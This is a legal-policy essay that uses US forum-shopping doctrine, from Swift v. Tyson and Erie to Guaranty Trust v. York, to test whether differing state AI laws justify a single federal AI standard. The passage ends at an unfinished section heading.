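# Forum shopping and differing state laws as an argument about uniform national AI rules

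## Which law governs a lawsuit in the United States, and the argument to be tested

Forum shopping means choosing the court in which to sue, or be sued, because its law or procedure favours you. It can happen wherever more than one court has the power to hear a dispute. *The Culture of Forum Shopping in the United States* (2025) points out that most legal systems keep the parties' choice narrow. American litigants, however, can often choose between state and federal courts, and among the courts of different states. In Erie Railroad v. Tompkins (1938), the US Supreme Court overruled a precedent nearly a hundred years old, partly because litigants had used it to select the law that would govern their case through their choice of court.

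The same complaint might apply to state laws on artificial intelligence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts nearly 100 such measures across 38 states, and since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have tried to replace state laws with one national standard. If it was wrong for an injured man's rights to depend on which courthouse he entered, perhaps it is also wrong for the rights of a chatbot's user, or the duties of its developer, to depend on the state. Whether that follows depends on some American legal procedure that readers elsewhere may not know.

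### State courts, federal courts and the way into each

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the fifty states. Each state has its own constitution, legislature, legal codes and judges. State courts receive over 100 million cases a year, compared with roughly 400,000 in the federal courts, according to *United States*, a guide for foreign readers by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

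Every state has at least one federal trial court, called a district court. There are 94 district courts in all, with regional courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. The Federal Judicial Center's *The U.S. Legal System* (2014) explains that the Supreme Court will take an appeal from a state's highest court only if the case involves the Constitution or federal law. The Ohio Supreme Court is therefore the final authority on questions that involve only Ohio law, and no court is responsible for making Ohio law consistent with Texas law.

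Legislatures enact statutes, while judges make common law by deciding disputes and giving reasons that lower courts in the same system must follow in later cases. Much of American injury and contract law developed this way, state by state, so two states can differ on what a manufacturer owes its customers even if neither legislature has voted on the matter.

A federal court can hear a dispute that involves no federal law if the parties are citizens of different states and the sum at stake is large enough. This power, called diversity jurisdiction, was meant to protect outsiders from state courts that might favour their own people. Under the U.S. Code's *Diversity of citizenship; amount in controversy; costs*, a corporation is a citizen of every state that has incorporated it and of the state where it has its principal place of business.

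The plaintiff picks the first court. If that is a state court, the defendant may be able to remove the case, which means transferring it to the federal court for the same area. Only defendants can remove a case, and under the U.S. Code they cannot do so if diversity is the only ground for federal jurisdiction and any defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. This exception matters for technology firms. For example, a developer with its head office in California ordinarily has to stay in California state court if a Texan sues it there.

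### Finding the governing law

In 1789, Congress passed a statute, now called the Rules of Decision Act, that governs which law federal judges apply in diversity cases. Under its present wording, in the U.S. Code's *State laws as rules of decision* (2021), the laws of the states "shall be regarded as rules of decision in civil actions" in the federal courts, except where the Constitution, treaties or Acts of Congress require otherwise. For almost a century before Erie, federal judges read "laws" to exclude much of the states' common law, and developed their own general law in its place. Erie ended that reading but left the exception for Acts of Congress intact, and any federal AI statute would rely on that exception.

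Congress added that state laws bind federal courts only "in cases where they apply", but that phrase doesn't specify which state's law applies when a dispute involves several states. Courts decide that using choice-of-law rules, and each state has its own. An older approach applies the law of the place where the injury happened, while a newer one applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the events and the parties.

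A 2006 Nevada decision, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Choice of Law and the Erie Doctrine*, shows how odd the results can look. Heather Simmons, an Arizona resident, was driving through southern Nevada when her car hit spilled diesel fuel and overturned, leaving her quadriplegic. She blamed the car's roof, among other things, and sued both General Motors, a Delaware company based in Michigan, and the independent Arizona dealer who had sold her the car. The Nevada Supreme Court began with the law of the place of injury and asked whether another state had a closer connection. It found none for General Motors, so Nevada law governed that claim, but it chose Arizona law for the dealer. The difference could have decided the case, because Simmons was alleged to have been speeding, and a plaintiff whom the jury finds more than half to blame can still recover something in Arizona but not in Nevada.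 Simmons's choice of court had not determined either governing law. Nevada's choice-of-law rule had also changed over time. Its judges had followed the place of injury, then from 1996 counted each state's contacts with the dispute, and they abandoned that count in this case.

A federal court in Nevada would have had to divide the claims in the same way. According to the Federal Judicial Center, a federal court hearing a diversity case applies the law of the state where it sits. That includes the state's choice-of-law rules, as the Supreme Court held in Klaxon v. Stentor (1941). *Horizontal Choice of Law in Federal Court* (2022) reports that federal courts still follow this rule in diversity cases, though scholars have called for exceptions.

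### One invented dispute

Suppose a woman living in State A asks a chatbot which cleaning products she can safely mix, follows its answer and damages her lungs. The developer designed the chatbot in State B, where it is incorporated and has its head office. She can sue in State B. She can also sue in State A if the developer does enough business there for the state's courts to have power over it. Each state has a state court and a federal court, so there are four possible courts.

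Vertical forum shopping is the choice between a state court and a federal court in the same state. Before Erie, State A's state and federal courts might have held the developer to different standards of care. Today both must apply the law that State A's own courts would apply, although judges, juries and procedure still differ. The developer can also shop vertically, by removing a case filed in State A's state court to federal court. It cannot remove a case filed in State B's state court, because State B is its home.

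Horizontal forum shopping is the choice between courts in different states or districts. Suppose a plaintiff is injured in State A by a product designed in State B. If the courts of both states follow the law of the place of injury, State A's standard of care governs wherever she sues. If State B's courts instead decide that the place of design has the more significant relationship to the case, she can get State B's standard by suing there. Time limits may also give her a reason to sue in State B. According to Open Casebook's simplified teaching account, a state court traditionally applies its own time limit even when another state's law governs the rest of the case, so a claim that has expired in State A may still be allowed in State B. Choosing between state and federal court within one state offers no such advantage, because the federal court must apply the state's time limit.

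In a different case, nobody has been injured, but State A has passed a law requiring any developer that serves its residents to warn them that they are talking to a machine. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and State B has no such law. The developer faces different rules in the two states, and complying with the stricter one may cost it money across the whole country. It cannot avoid the duty by choosing a court, because the duty comes from having users in State A. It could avoid the duty only by no longer serving them. This difference between state laws may seriously burden business, but it is a different problem from an outcome that depends on where a lawsuit is filed.

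### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, classifies preemption by how Congress makes its purpose known. In express preemption, the statute explicitly bars states from regulating some matter. Otherwise, courts have to infer Congress's purpose. They find field preemption where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add even consistent rules, as with nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. They find conflict preemption where a firm cannot obey both federal and state rules, or where the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

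The reach of an express preemption clause depends heavily on its exact words. Congress barred states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California rules on that ground, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules. The Court has also read a bar on state "requirements" to cover common-law duties, and therefore to block injury suits, unless there is evidence that Congress meant otherwise. But it let such suits proceed when the clause, in a boating safety statute, referred to "a law or regulation" instead.

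A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more than the federal rule does, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor, because a state law that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent with it. By contrast, where a federal car safety standard exists, a state may keep a standard on the same aspect of a car's performance only if it is identical to the federal one.

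Congress often limits preemption with a saving clause, which is meant to keep named kinds of state law in force but does not guarantee that result. The saving clause in the car safety statute preserves common-law liability. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Court relied on that clause in holding that Congress had not expressly preempted an injury suit, but it still held that the suit was impliedly preempted.

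A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing rules for a fixed time, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, included no federal oversight to replace the state oversight it would have removed.

### The argument for uniform rules

Supporters of a national AI standard argue mostly from the cost of obeying many rules at once. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes, called for a single standard and "not 50 discordant State ones". For Castro (2025), in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, AI is like an aircraft, which nobody wants under different safety rules in each state it crosses. Castro does accuse campaigners of "forum-shopping for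 the friendliest legislature", but that is shopping for a place to pass a law, and no court comes into it. An argument from forum shopping in the ordinary sense has to run through lawsuits:

1. It is unjust for the outcome of a dispute to depend on the court that hears it.
2. In Erie the Supreme Court treated such outcomes as grave enough to overrule nearly a century of precedent.
3. Differing state AI rules produce such outcomes.
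4. A single federal rule would end them.
5. Ending them is worth what is lost when the state rules go.

If all five hold, Congress should replace differing state AI rules with one federal rule.

Premise 2 lends authority to premise 1, and at least part of premise 2 is well founded. The Federal Judicial Center's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (2020) lists the removal of a major incentive for forum shopping among the most significant parts of the decision's legacy. But Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that the Court would not have abandoned such a settled doctrine if it had not also been unconstitutional. How much forum shopping influenced the decision is therefore open to dispute.

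State AI rules plainly differ, but premise 3 also requires that the difference change who wins, or how much they win, depending on where someone files. A chatbot injury suit might meet that requirement, but the warning law in the invented example does not.

For premise 4 to hold, judges in fifty state systems and 94 federal districts would have to read the federal rule alike. The Supreme Court could correct those who read it differently, but it chooses most of the cases it hears. The rule would also have to cover the suits in which forum shopping happens. If Congress displaced state AI statutes but preserved common-law injury claims, plaintiffs could still choose between states.

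Premise 5 is a value judgment, and the debate over preemption long predates AI. Defenders of broad preemption point to uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents point to policy experiments, voters' closer control over state government, and injury suits that catch harms regulators missed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found much the same division over AI. One side fears that a tangle of state rules would hurt innovation, while the other thinks the technology is moving so fast that experimentation is worth more than uniformity. Hung disputes the assumption that uniformity is stabilising. Castro replies that states should not run experiments that burden the rest of the country.

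### The rival argument

Erie can also serve the other side. The rival argument runs as follows:

- R1. Before Erie, federal courts tried to build one common law for the whole country, while state courts kept to their own.
- R2. Each state therefore had two laws in force on the same question, and a litigant could choose between them by choosing a court.
- R3. Erie took away that choice by making federal courts follow state law. The price was national uniformity, since the states remained free to differ from one another.
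- R4. A decision that cured forum shopping by giving up national uniformity is no authority for curing it by imposing national uniformity.

Brandeis wrote in Erie that the old doctrine, which was meant to make law uniform across the country, had "prevented uniformity in the administration of the law of the state" (opinion on FindLaw). *The Real Risk of Forum Shopping*, a mock dissent by the law professor Borchers, likewise treats vertical forum shopping as the evil that Erie was aimed at. Borchers also dislikes horizontal forum shopping and would abandon the Klaxon rule.

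The rival argument has a modest version, that Erie does not support a federal AI rule, and a bolder one, that the Court's respect for state law in Erie counts against such a rule. The bolder version has to deal with an exception Brandeis made for matters governed by "acts of Congress". In Erie, the Court stopped federal judges from making law for the states, but an AI statute would come from Congress. A supporter of uniform rules can also answer the modest version, by granting that Brandeis was concerned with two courthouses in one state and arguing that the unfairness is at least as great when the courthouses are in different states.

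### Where each premise meets its test

Premise 2 and steps R1 to R3 depend on what the Court did in Erie and in the cases that led up to it. Guaranty Trust v. York (1945), which concerns when a difference between two rules changes the outcome, tests premise 1, since some differences between courts may be too slight to be unjust. Klaxon and Ferens v. John Deere (1990) challenge both premises 1 and 2, because the Court left differences between states in place in those cases, and anyone who relies on Erie has to explain why.

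Only AI law can test premise 3. The lawsuits over chatbot harm bear on what a plaintiff or developer gains from being in one court rather than another. Colorado's AI law, which the developer xAI has challenged, and the California and New York laws on the most capable models may instead impose duties that stay the same wherever a case is heard.

The drug, device and pesticide cases are evidence on premise 4, because they show how far a federal safety rule displaces state injury law, and on premise 5, because injured people lost claims in some of them. Class actions and patents also test premise 4, because Congress made the court more uniform for class actions and the law uniform for patents, and litigants had years to adapt. The federal AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 bear on both premises, since their drafters had to choose which state laws to displace, what, if anything, to replace them with,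 and which state laws to save.

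## Swift v. Tyson, the taxicab case and Erie: why the Supreme Court gave up a uniform common law

The general law that federal judges applied before Erie came from a dispute over an unpaid bill. In 1836 Nathaniel Norton and Jairus Keith sold land in Maine to George Tyson of New York. Tyson paid part of the price by accepting a bill of exchange, a written order that bound him to pay about $1,540 six months later. Norton passed the bill to John Swift to settle an older debt. Tyson refused to pay because Norton and Keith did not own the land. Swift, a citizen of Maine, sued him in the federal court in New York.

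A person who took such a bill in good faith before it fell due, and gave something of value for it, could collect on it even if the original sale was a fraud. But Swift had only released an old debt in exchange for the bill, and several New York decisions held that this did not count as value. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as Swift v. Tyson (1842), Justice Joseph Story thought later New York decisions had cast doubt on the earlier ones. He still assumed that New York law was against Swift, and asked whether a federal court had to follow it.

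### Story's hope for one commercial law

Story's answer depended on the word "laws" in the Rules of Decision Act, which was then section 34 of the Judiciary Act of 1789. He wrote that court decisions are "at most, only evidence of what the laws are". Federal judges had to follow a state's statutes, its courts' readings of those statutes, and settled local rules on matters such as title to land. On ordinary contracts and commercial paper, however, state judges reasoned from general principles just as federal judges did, so their conclusions deserved respect but did not bind a federal court.

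Story borrowed a line from Cicero about a law that is the same at Rome and at Athens, for all peoples and at all times. He then held that releasing an old debt counts as value. Banks constantly took new notes in place of old ones, and he guessed that such exchanges made up more than half of all bank transactions.

A teaching note from Oxford University Press describes Story as especially concerned with creating a rational and uniform body of law that would help commerce and economic growth. The note adds that federal judges also had reason to distrust state rules because some might favour the state's own people. Today's supporters of a national AI standard make much the same case, but for developers instead of merchants.

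Story could not impose uniformity, though. The general law did not override state law under the Supremacy Clause, and the Supreme Court could not review a state court's ruling on a point of general law. The country would have one commercial law only if state judges chose to agree with federal ones. Young (2013), in *A General Defense of Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, reports that for some time they largely did. Merchants often cared more that a rule was settled than what the rule was, and a state that departed from the general law would have been at a disadvantage in a national market.

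### How far the general law spread

Federal judges extended the general law beyond commercial paper. By the 1880s it covered 26 doctrines, according to the historian Tony Freyer, whom Young cites, and most of the growth had come in accident claims and defaulted municipal bonds. People in those disputes cared a great deal about what the rule was, and many states had chosen their rules deliberately.

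In Gelpcke v. Dubuque (1863), the Supreme Court refused to follow a state court's reading of the state's own constitution, because that reading would have voided a city's bonds. In Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Baugh (1893), it held that a railroad was not liable to a worker injured by another employee's carelessness, and declined to apply the Ohio courts' exception for workers hurt by a superior. Justice Stephen Field, who had applied the Swift doctrine for decades, dissented and admitted that he had been wrong.

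A judge had to decide whether a question was general or local before anyone could say which law governed the case. Story had classed land titles as local, yet federal courts later disregarded state decisions on the meaning of local deeds and even of wills that left land. The questions they treated as general included negligence, punitive damages and whether a carrier could use a contract to avoid liability for its own carelessness. In a footnote to his Erie opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis observed that a standard digest of federal cases listed nearly 1,000 decisions on the distinction.

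According to the Federal Judicial Center's history of Erie, the general law also tended to favour corporate defendants. A railroad sued in state court by an injured worker from another state therefore had a strong reason to remove the case to federal court. At that time a corporation was a citizen only of the state where it was incorporated, so a large company was usually from out of state wherever it was sued.

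### The taxicab company that became a Tennessean

The best-known case of forum shopping under Swift began in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where the Brown and Yellow taxicab company wanted to be the only firm allowed to seek passengers and baggage at the railway station. The Louisville and Nashville Railroad was willing to grant this privilege. Kentucky's highest court had held since 1892 that such contracts were void, partly because they gave one firm a practical monopoly, but federal courts enforced them.

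Brown and Yellow was a Kentucky corporation, and so were the railroad and the rival Black and White company. A suit among the three would have had to go to a Kentucky state court, where Brown and Yellow would have lost. Its owners got round this in four steps:

1. In September 1925 they formed a new corporation of the same name in Tennessee.
2. They transferred the whole business to it and dissolved the Kentucky company.
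3. The new corporation signed the exclusive contract with the railroad, on 1 December 1925 according to Knappen (1926), in *Black & White Taxicab & Transfer Co. v. Brown & Yellow Taxicab*, the appeal court's decision.
4. Two months later it sued Black and White and the railroad in the federal court for western Kentucky, as a citizen of Tennessee suing citizens of Kentucky.

Black and White argued that the move to Tennessee was a fraud on the court's jurisdiction. Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the Supreme Court in 1928, replied that the owners' motives did not matter, and neither did the railroad's help in getting the case before a federal court. The owners had really transferred the business, so the new company was the true party to the dispute.

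Butler's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, then listed decisions from more than a dozen states that allowed contracts like this one. He found that only Indiana and Mississippi fully agreed with Kentucky, because the other courts that had struck down such contracts relied at least partly on a statute or a state constitution. He reasoned that state and federal courts looked to the same sources to discover the common law, and that the Kentucky judges had got it wrong on this point. Black and White therefore had to stop interfering with the contract.

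The owners reincorporated in Tennessee to get into federal court in Kentucky. Tennessee's own law on station contracts played no part. This report calls that vertical forum shopping, and it worked because state and federal courts in Kentucky applied different rules to the same contract at the same station.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by Brandeis and Justice Harlan Stone. He thought Butler's reasoning assumed a body of law that existed independently of the states and that judges could discover. In his view, the common law enforced in Kentucky was "the law of that State existing by the authority of that State", so Kentucky's highest court should have final authority over it. He would still have left Swift in place, but would not have extended it further.

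It is uncertain how common such manoeuvres were. Suzanna Sherry, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggested in a 2011 article excerpted by the Federal Judicial Center that the taxicab case may have been the only abuse of its kind. Reincorporation alone would not work today, because a corporation's principal place of business now also counts towards its citizenship. Congress could make that change without altering the law that governed the contract. A more ordinary way to get the federal rule was for a company that really was from another state to remove the case to federal court.

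### Harry Tompkins's two choices

Early on 27 July 1934, Harry Tompkins, a 27-year-old factory worker, was walking home along a footpath beside the Erie Railroad's tracks at Hughestown, Pennsylvania. As a freight train passed in the dark, something that looked like an open door sticking out from one of the cars struck him, and he lost an arm.

The railroad argued that under Pennsylvania law, people who walked along the tracks rather than across them were trespassers, and that it was liable to them only for wanton or wilful injury, not for ordinary carelessness. Tompkins denied that the Pennsylvania courts had settled on this rule, and added that he had been hit where another path crossed the tracks. He did not need to win either point under the general law, which required a railroad to take care towards people on a path that the public had long and openly used.

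Tompkins was a citizen of Pennsylvania and the railroad was a New York corporation, so a federal court could hear the case. Young, drawing on the historian Edward Purcell, explains that Tompkins chose a federal court to escape the Pennsylvania rule. He also chose one in New York rather than Pennsylvania. The federal appeals court for New York readily applied the general law, while the one for Pennsylvania pressed its trial judges to defer to local decisions.

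So Tompkins shopped vertically and horizontally at once. His horizontal choice shows that even the federal courts did not apply the general law uniformly, which is awkward for anyone who looks back on it as a uniform system. A New York state court would not have served him as well, because New York then followed the law of the place of injury, which was Pennsylvania (Doernberg, 2019, *The Unseen Track of Erie Railroad*).

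The plan worked at first. A jury awarded Tompkins $30,000, and the appeals court upheld the award without deciding what Pennsylvania law was. The court drew the general rule from other federal decisions, cases in Texas, Kentucky, North Carolina and Missouri, and a summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges.

The railroad took the case to the Supreme Court but did not ask it to overrule Swift. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the railroad's lawyer knew that the doctrine was generally useful to corporate defendants. He argued only that federal courts should follow a state rule once the state's courts had made it clear and definite. On 25 April 1938 the justices went further and overruled Swift by six votes to two.

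The Supreme Court did not decide what Pennsylvania law was, and sent the case back for the appeals court to find out. That court concluded that the railroad had owed Tompkins no duty of care. He had not proved reckless and wanton negligence, so he lost the whole $30,000, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case again.

General federal common law helped a corporation keep out a local competitor in the taxicab case, but in Erie it helped an injured man against a corporation, until the Court took that advantage away. It may have favoured companies on average, but either side can benefit when state and federal courts in the same place apply different rules. If differences between state AI laws do give people a reason to shop for a court, we have no reason to assume that only plaintiffs, or only developers, will gain.

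### Brandeis's three grounds

Brandeis began with the statute. Charles Warren, a historian of the Supreme Court, had found a handwritten draft of section 34 that referred to both the states' statutes and their "unwritten or common law". Congress had shortened this to "the laws of the several States". Warren thought the change was stylistic. Brandeis agreed and concluded that "laws" had always included common law and that Story had misread the Act.

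This was weak evidence because, as Young concedes while defending the decision, Congress may change a draft in order to change its meaning. He would rest the argument on the enacted words, which don't distinguish between written and unwritten law. Sherry, in the 2011 article, reads the same words differently, arguing that in 1789 "the several states" meant the states taken together, so Congress was telling federal courts to develop their own common law.

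Brandeis's second ground was that Swift had not, in practice, produced the uniformity Story hoped for, because state courts kept following their own opinions. He cited an 1888 book that listed 28 pages of conflicts between state and federal courts. The line between general and local law had also created new uncertainty. Brandeis thought the doctrine's worst effect was that it discriminated against a state's own citizens.

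Suppose that before Erie a Kentuckian and a Tennessee company had a dispute over something that happened in Kentucky. If the company sued, it could choose state or federal court, depending on which applied the law that favored it. If it chose state court, the Kentuckian, as a local defendant, could not remove the case to federal court. If the Kentuckian sued first in state court, the company could remove the case. The Kentuckian could get the federal rule by suing in federal court, but could not hold the company to Kentucky's rule if the company preferred the federal one. An out-of-state plaintiff could even lose on a point of law in the state's highest court, drop the suit, and start again in federal court.

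Brandeis wrote in Erie that Swift had made equal protection of the law impossible, because diversity jurisdiction, which was supposed to protect outsiders, gave them an advantage. He objected to a particular form of forum shopping, in which two rules governed the same conduct in the same state and one side had the better chance of choosing between them. He did not complain that Kentucky and Indiana differed from Ohio on station contracts. Someone who cites Erie against differences between state AI laws therefore needs a further argument for why an objection to two rules within one state also applies to different rules in different states.

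Brandeis's complaint about uniformity also weakens the rival argument that the Court ended forum shopping by sacrificing national uniformity (step R3). By his account, Swift had never produced that uniformity, largely because state judges were free to ignore it. The Court's decision to give up a failed attempt is poor evidence of what the justices would have thought of a uniform law that state judges had to obey.

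The third ground was the Constitution. Brandeis wrote that none of its provisions gave federal courts the power to declare common law for the states, and that by declaring it anyway they had "invaded rights" the Constitution reserved to the states. He did not name the provision they had violated, and critics have faulted him for this ever since.

Justice Brandeis made clear in Erie how much the constitutional ground mattered. If the case had raised only a question of how to read the statute, he wrote, "we should not be prepared to abandon a doctrine so widely applied". Just before that sentence, he had mentioned the "injustice and confusion" that Swift caused as reasons people had urged for limiting diversity jurisdiction. He also cited bills in Congress that would have ended the doctrine. He therefore knew about the harms of forum shopping and still said that the Court would have kept Swift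 if its only fault had been misreading the statute.

Premise 2 of the argument for uniform rules, that the Court treated such outcomes as grave enough to overrule nearly a century of precedent, is therefore too strong. Forum shopping helped to discredit Swift, but by Brandeis's own account it was not enough reason to overrule it. Justice Stanley Reed comes closer to the premise. He voted with Brandeis and accepted everything except the constitutional ground, which he thought unnecessary because the misreading of the statute and the doctrine's record were enough. The Court also gave more weight to equal outcomes in later cases, starting with Guaranty Trust v. York (1945), so a supporter of uniform rules might do better to rely on those than on Erie.

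### The exception for Acts of Congress

Brandeis made an exception in Erie for matters governed by Acts of Congress, so the decision settles only what federal judges should do when Congress has not legislated. They would apply state law to a chatbot developer's duty of care unless Congress passed a statute on it, in which case they would apply the statute. Erie therefore neither forbids such a statute nor recommends one.

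Read literally, however, one sentence in the opinion might rule out a federal statute on AI liability. Brandeis wrote that Congress has "no power to declare substantive rules of common law" for a state, whether in commercial law or in the law of torts (civil injuries).

The literal reading does not fit the commerce power, Congress's authority over trade between the states. In the Shreveport Rate Case of 1914, the Court had already let the federal government regulate railroad rates within a single state where that was necessary to regulate rates between states. In 1937 it read the power even more broadly. Congress could very probably have set by statute the duty the Erie Railroad owed to people walking beside its tracks, as both Young and Sherry accept. Its power to regulate a chatbot that one company offers to users in every state looks clearer still.

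The two scholars draw opposite conclusions from this. Sherry thinks it shows that Erie's constitutional ground was wrong. She sees nothing in the Constitution that would stop federal courts from making the rule if Congress could have made it, and she maintains that the founding generation thought the branches' powers over the states extended equally far.

Young thinks Brandeis worded the sentence badly and meant that Congress cannot give federal judges a general licence to make common law. Congress can displace state law, but only by passing a statute. That is hard to do, and the states have a voice in the process because they are represented in Congress, as they are not in the federal courts. Sherry objects that Brandeis's opinion contains no such theory.

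Young's reading seems the better guide to what the decision now stands for, because it explains the exception and does not depend on a narrow commerce power. But a supporter of a federal AI statute can accept either reading, since Congress has the power to enact one under both.

Brandeis accepted some federal common law. As Doernberg notes, he wrote that there is no federal "general" common law, and on the same day he applied federal common law in another opinion, Hinderlider v. La Plata River. That case concerned the water of a river that flowed through two states, so neither state could sensibly have had final authority over it.

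### A uniform law that state judges had to obey

Unlike Story's general law, a federal statute would bind state judges under the Supremacy Clause. So Swift's failure doesn't prove that a federal AI rule would fail. Shipping law is a closer comparison, because there the Court did the opposite of what it did in Erie and turned the old general law into federal law that bound state courts.

In Southern Pacific v. Jensen (1917), a dock worker's family claimed for his death under a state workers' compensation statute. The Supreme Court refused the claim, holding that state law could not disturb the "proper harmony and uniformity" of maritime law. State judges now had to follow a uniform rule on such questions, but courts still had to work out which matters needed one and which they could leave to the states. One scholar called the result "the Devil's Own Mess", and the Court conceded in 1994 that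 its cases did not draw the line clearly or even consistently.

Young expects the same method would produce worse results in ordinary injury and contract law, because maritime law is a narrow field with fairly clear boundaries and federal statutes now govern its most important questions. He also doubts how uniform federal law is, since the federal appeals courts openly disagree.

These arguments concern law made by judges, and a carefully drafted statute could avoid some of the difficulty, but not all of it. If Congress made one rule for "AI" and left the rest of injury law to the states, judges would still have to decide which law governed each case. A claim that a chatbot gave dangerous advice might fall under the federal AI rule or under ordinary state product liability law, much as a railroad accident could once fall under general or local law.

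### The quarrel over Erie

The first critic of Erie was Butler, who had written the taxicab opinion ten years earlier. He objected mainly to the procedure. Nobody had asked the Court to overrule Swift, and neither side had argued the constitutional question. An Act of 1937 required courts to notify the Attorney General when the constitutionality of a federal statute was in question, so that the government could be heard. The majority had not done this, and had refused to hear the case argued again. The majority said it was not striking down section 34, only the way courts had applied it. Butler thought this was only a difference in wording, since the decision took from Congress a power that nobody had challenged.

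Butler would have ruled against Tompkins anyway. He thought the evidence showed that Tompkins had seen the train coming, after a warning from its whistle and headlight, and had had time and space to step aside. Butler's complaint about procedure has some force, because the lawyers had the least chance to test Erie's broadest claims, but it does not show that those claims were wrong.

Sherry makes a broader criticism in *Normalizing Erie*. She argues that in several other fields, federal courts protect national interests that Congress has never written down. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, they strike down state laws that unduly burden commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Under implied preemption, they set aside state laws that obstruct a federal statute. In each field, judges start by presuming that state law applies but give up that presumption if the federal interest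 is strong enough, which they can almost never do under Erie.

She attributes the difference to timing. The Court decided Erie just after years of conflict over judges who had struck down economic legislation, when fear of judicial overreach was at its height. She would replace the near-ban with the ordinary presumption. Judges could then consider unwritten federal interests, and she mentions an integrated national market for consumer goods as one of them.

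That proposal would matter for AI because a federal court might then make a national rule for chatbot injuries without waiting for Congress. Unless the rule also bound state courts, it would bring back part of what Brandeis objected to. Sherry's examples also differ in how much new law a judge has to make. Striking down a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause removes one burden on trade, but a judge who sets a national standard of care for a whole class of products has to write a new rule to replace the states' own.

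Her 2011 criticism bears more directly on uniform AI rules. She wrote that Erie "simply replaced the vertical forum-shopping of Swift with horizontal forum-shopping". She argues that if forum shopping was a good reason to get rid of Swift, there is no reason to be satisfied with what followed.

Young accepts that state laws differ under Erie but disputes that this is a defect. He argues that some difference between states is unavoidable in a federal system and is the point of having one. He thinks any effective cure would do more harm than the differences do. This answers the claim that Erie is incoherent, since one can consistently object to two rules in one state while accepting fifty rules in fifty states. It does not show that every difference is worth keeping, and Young mainly objects to judges removing the differences on their own authority.

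Young also notes that the states have made commercial law, Story's own subject, fairly uniform by adopting the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute dating from 1952. Merchants therefore got much of what Story wanted without a federal rule. Businesses that operate across state lines now worry more about injury claims and consumer protection, and Young thinks federal preemption is probably the only way back to a general law in those fields.

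## Guaranty Trust v. York: when a difference in rules counts as changing the outcome

After Erie, federal judges in diversity cases had to apply state substantive law but still followed their own procedure, and it was often hard to tell whether a rule was substantive or procedural. Erie itself had not raised this problem, because a railroad's duty of care to someone walking beside its tracks is clearly substantive. A time limit for suing is harder to classify, because it has no bearing on who was in the wrong, yet a plaintiff who misses it loses the case.

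The U.S. Supreme Court took up time limits in *Guaranty Trust Co. v. York* (1945). In 1930 the Van Sweringen Corporation issued $30 million in notes, with the Guaranty Trust Company as trustee for the noteholders. Guaranty and other banks then lent large sums to companies that the Van Sweringen brothers controlled. By October 1931 the corporation could not pay its debts, and Guaranty cooperated in a plan to buy the notes for half their face value in cash, plus twenty shares of stock for each $1,000 note. The offer closed that December.

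York received $6,000 of the notes as a gift in 1934 from someone who had not accepted the offer. In January 1942 she sued Guaranty in federal court on behalf of all the noteholders who had not accepted it. She alleged that Guaranty, as trustee, had failed to protect them and had not disclosed its own interest in the plan.

A New York state court might have dismissed York's claim as too late. But her suit was in equity, the body of law inherited from the English Court of Chancery, and judges in equity had never treated time limits as absolute. The federal appeals court held that a federal judge hearing an equity claim did not have to apply New York's limit.

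The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a federal court had to follow a state's rule if ignoring it would "significantly affect the result of a litigation" compared with the same claim, between the same parties, in state court. The result should not change because an out-of-state litigant had gone to federal court instead of "a State court a block away". He did not rest the decision on whether a time limit was "substance" or "procedure", since lawyers used those words differently for different problems. Lawyers came to call Frankfurter's standard the outcome-determinative test. A difference between two rules is outcome-determinative if it would change who wins or how much is paid.

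The Court never decided whether York had sued too late under New York law. Justice Wiley Rutledge, dissenting, wanted the appeals court to settle that first, because the answer might have made the larger question irrelevant to her case.

Rutledge also worried that each state could apply its own time limit to claims under another state's law. He feared that a corporate trustee might confine its presence to states with short limits, and that noteholders who had to sue it there would lose claims still valid under the law that created them. The notes had been sold across the country, and before York a federal court in equity could disregard a short state limit. Frankfurter's rule made federal and state courts in New York apply the same limit, but it also removed a protection against differences between New York and other states. Supporters of national AI rules can fairly cite Rutledge on that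 drawback, though he was defending the discretion of federal judges and thought any change should come from Congress.

### Why almost any rule can decide a case

The Supreme Court soon applied York's test to rules that matter much less than a time limit. In Ragan v. Merchants Transfer (1949), an injured plaintiff filed suit before the Kansas time limit ran out, but the federal marshal delivered the summons after it had. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the national code for federal trial courts, a suit begins when the plaintiff files it, but under Kansas law it began when the summons was delivered. The Court applied the Kansas rule, so the plaintiff lost.

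The same reasoning has no obvious limit. Suppose a state court allows thirty days to answer a complaint, while the federal court in the same city allows twenty. A defendant who answers on the twenty-fifth day may lose in federal court for being late, but would have been on time in state court. Read literally, York would require the federal judge to adopt the state's deadline and every other state rule that somebody had relied on instead of the federal one, leaving federal courts with no procedure of their own.

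The literal test can also miss a difference that matters. In Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan (1949), the Court held that federal judges had to enforce a New Jersey rule requiring small shareholders who sued on a company's behalf to post a bond for the other side's costs. A shareholder could win with or without a bond, so the rule did not strictly determine the outcome. But a shareholder who could not afford the bond had a strong reason to look for a court that did not require one.

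### Two repairs, in 1958 and 1965

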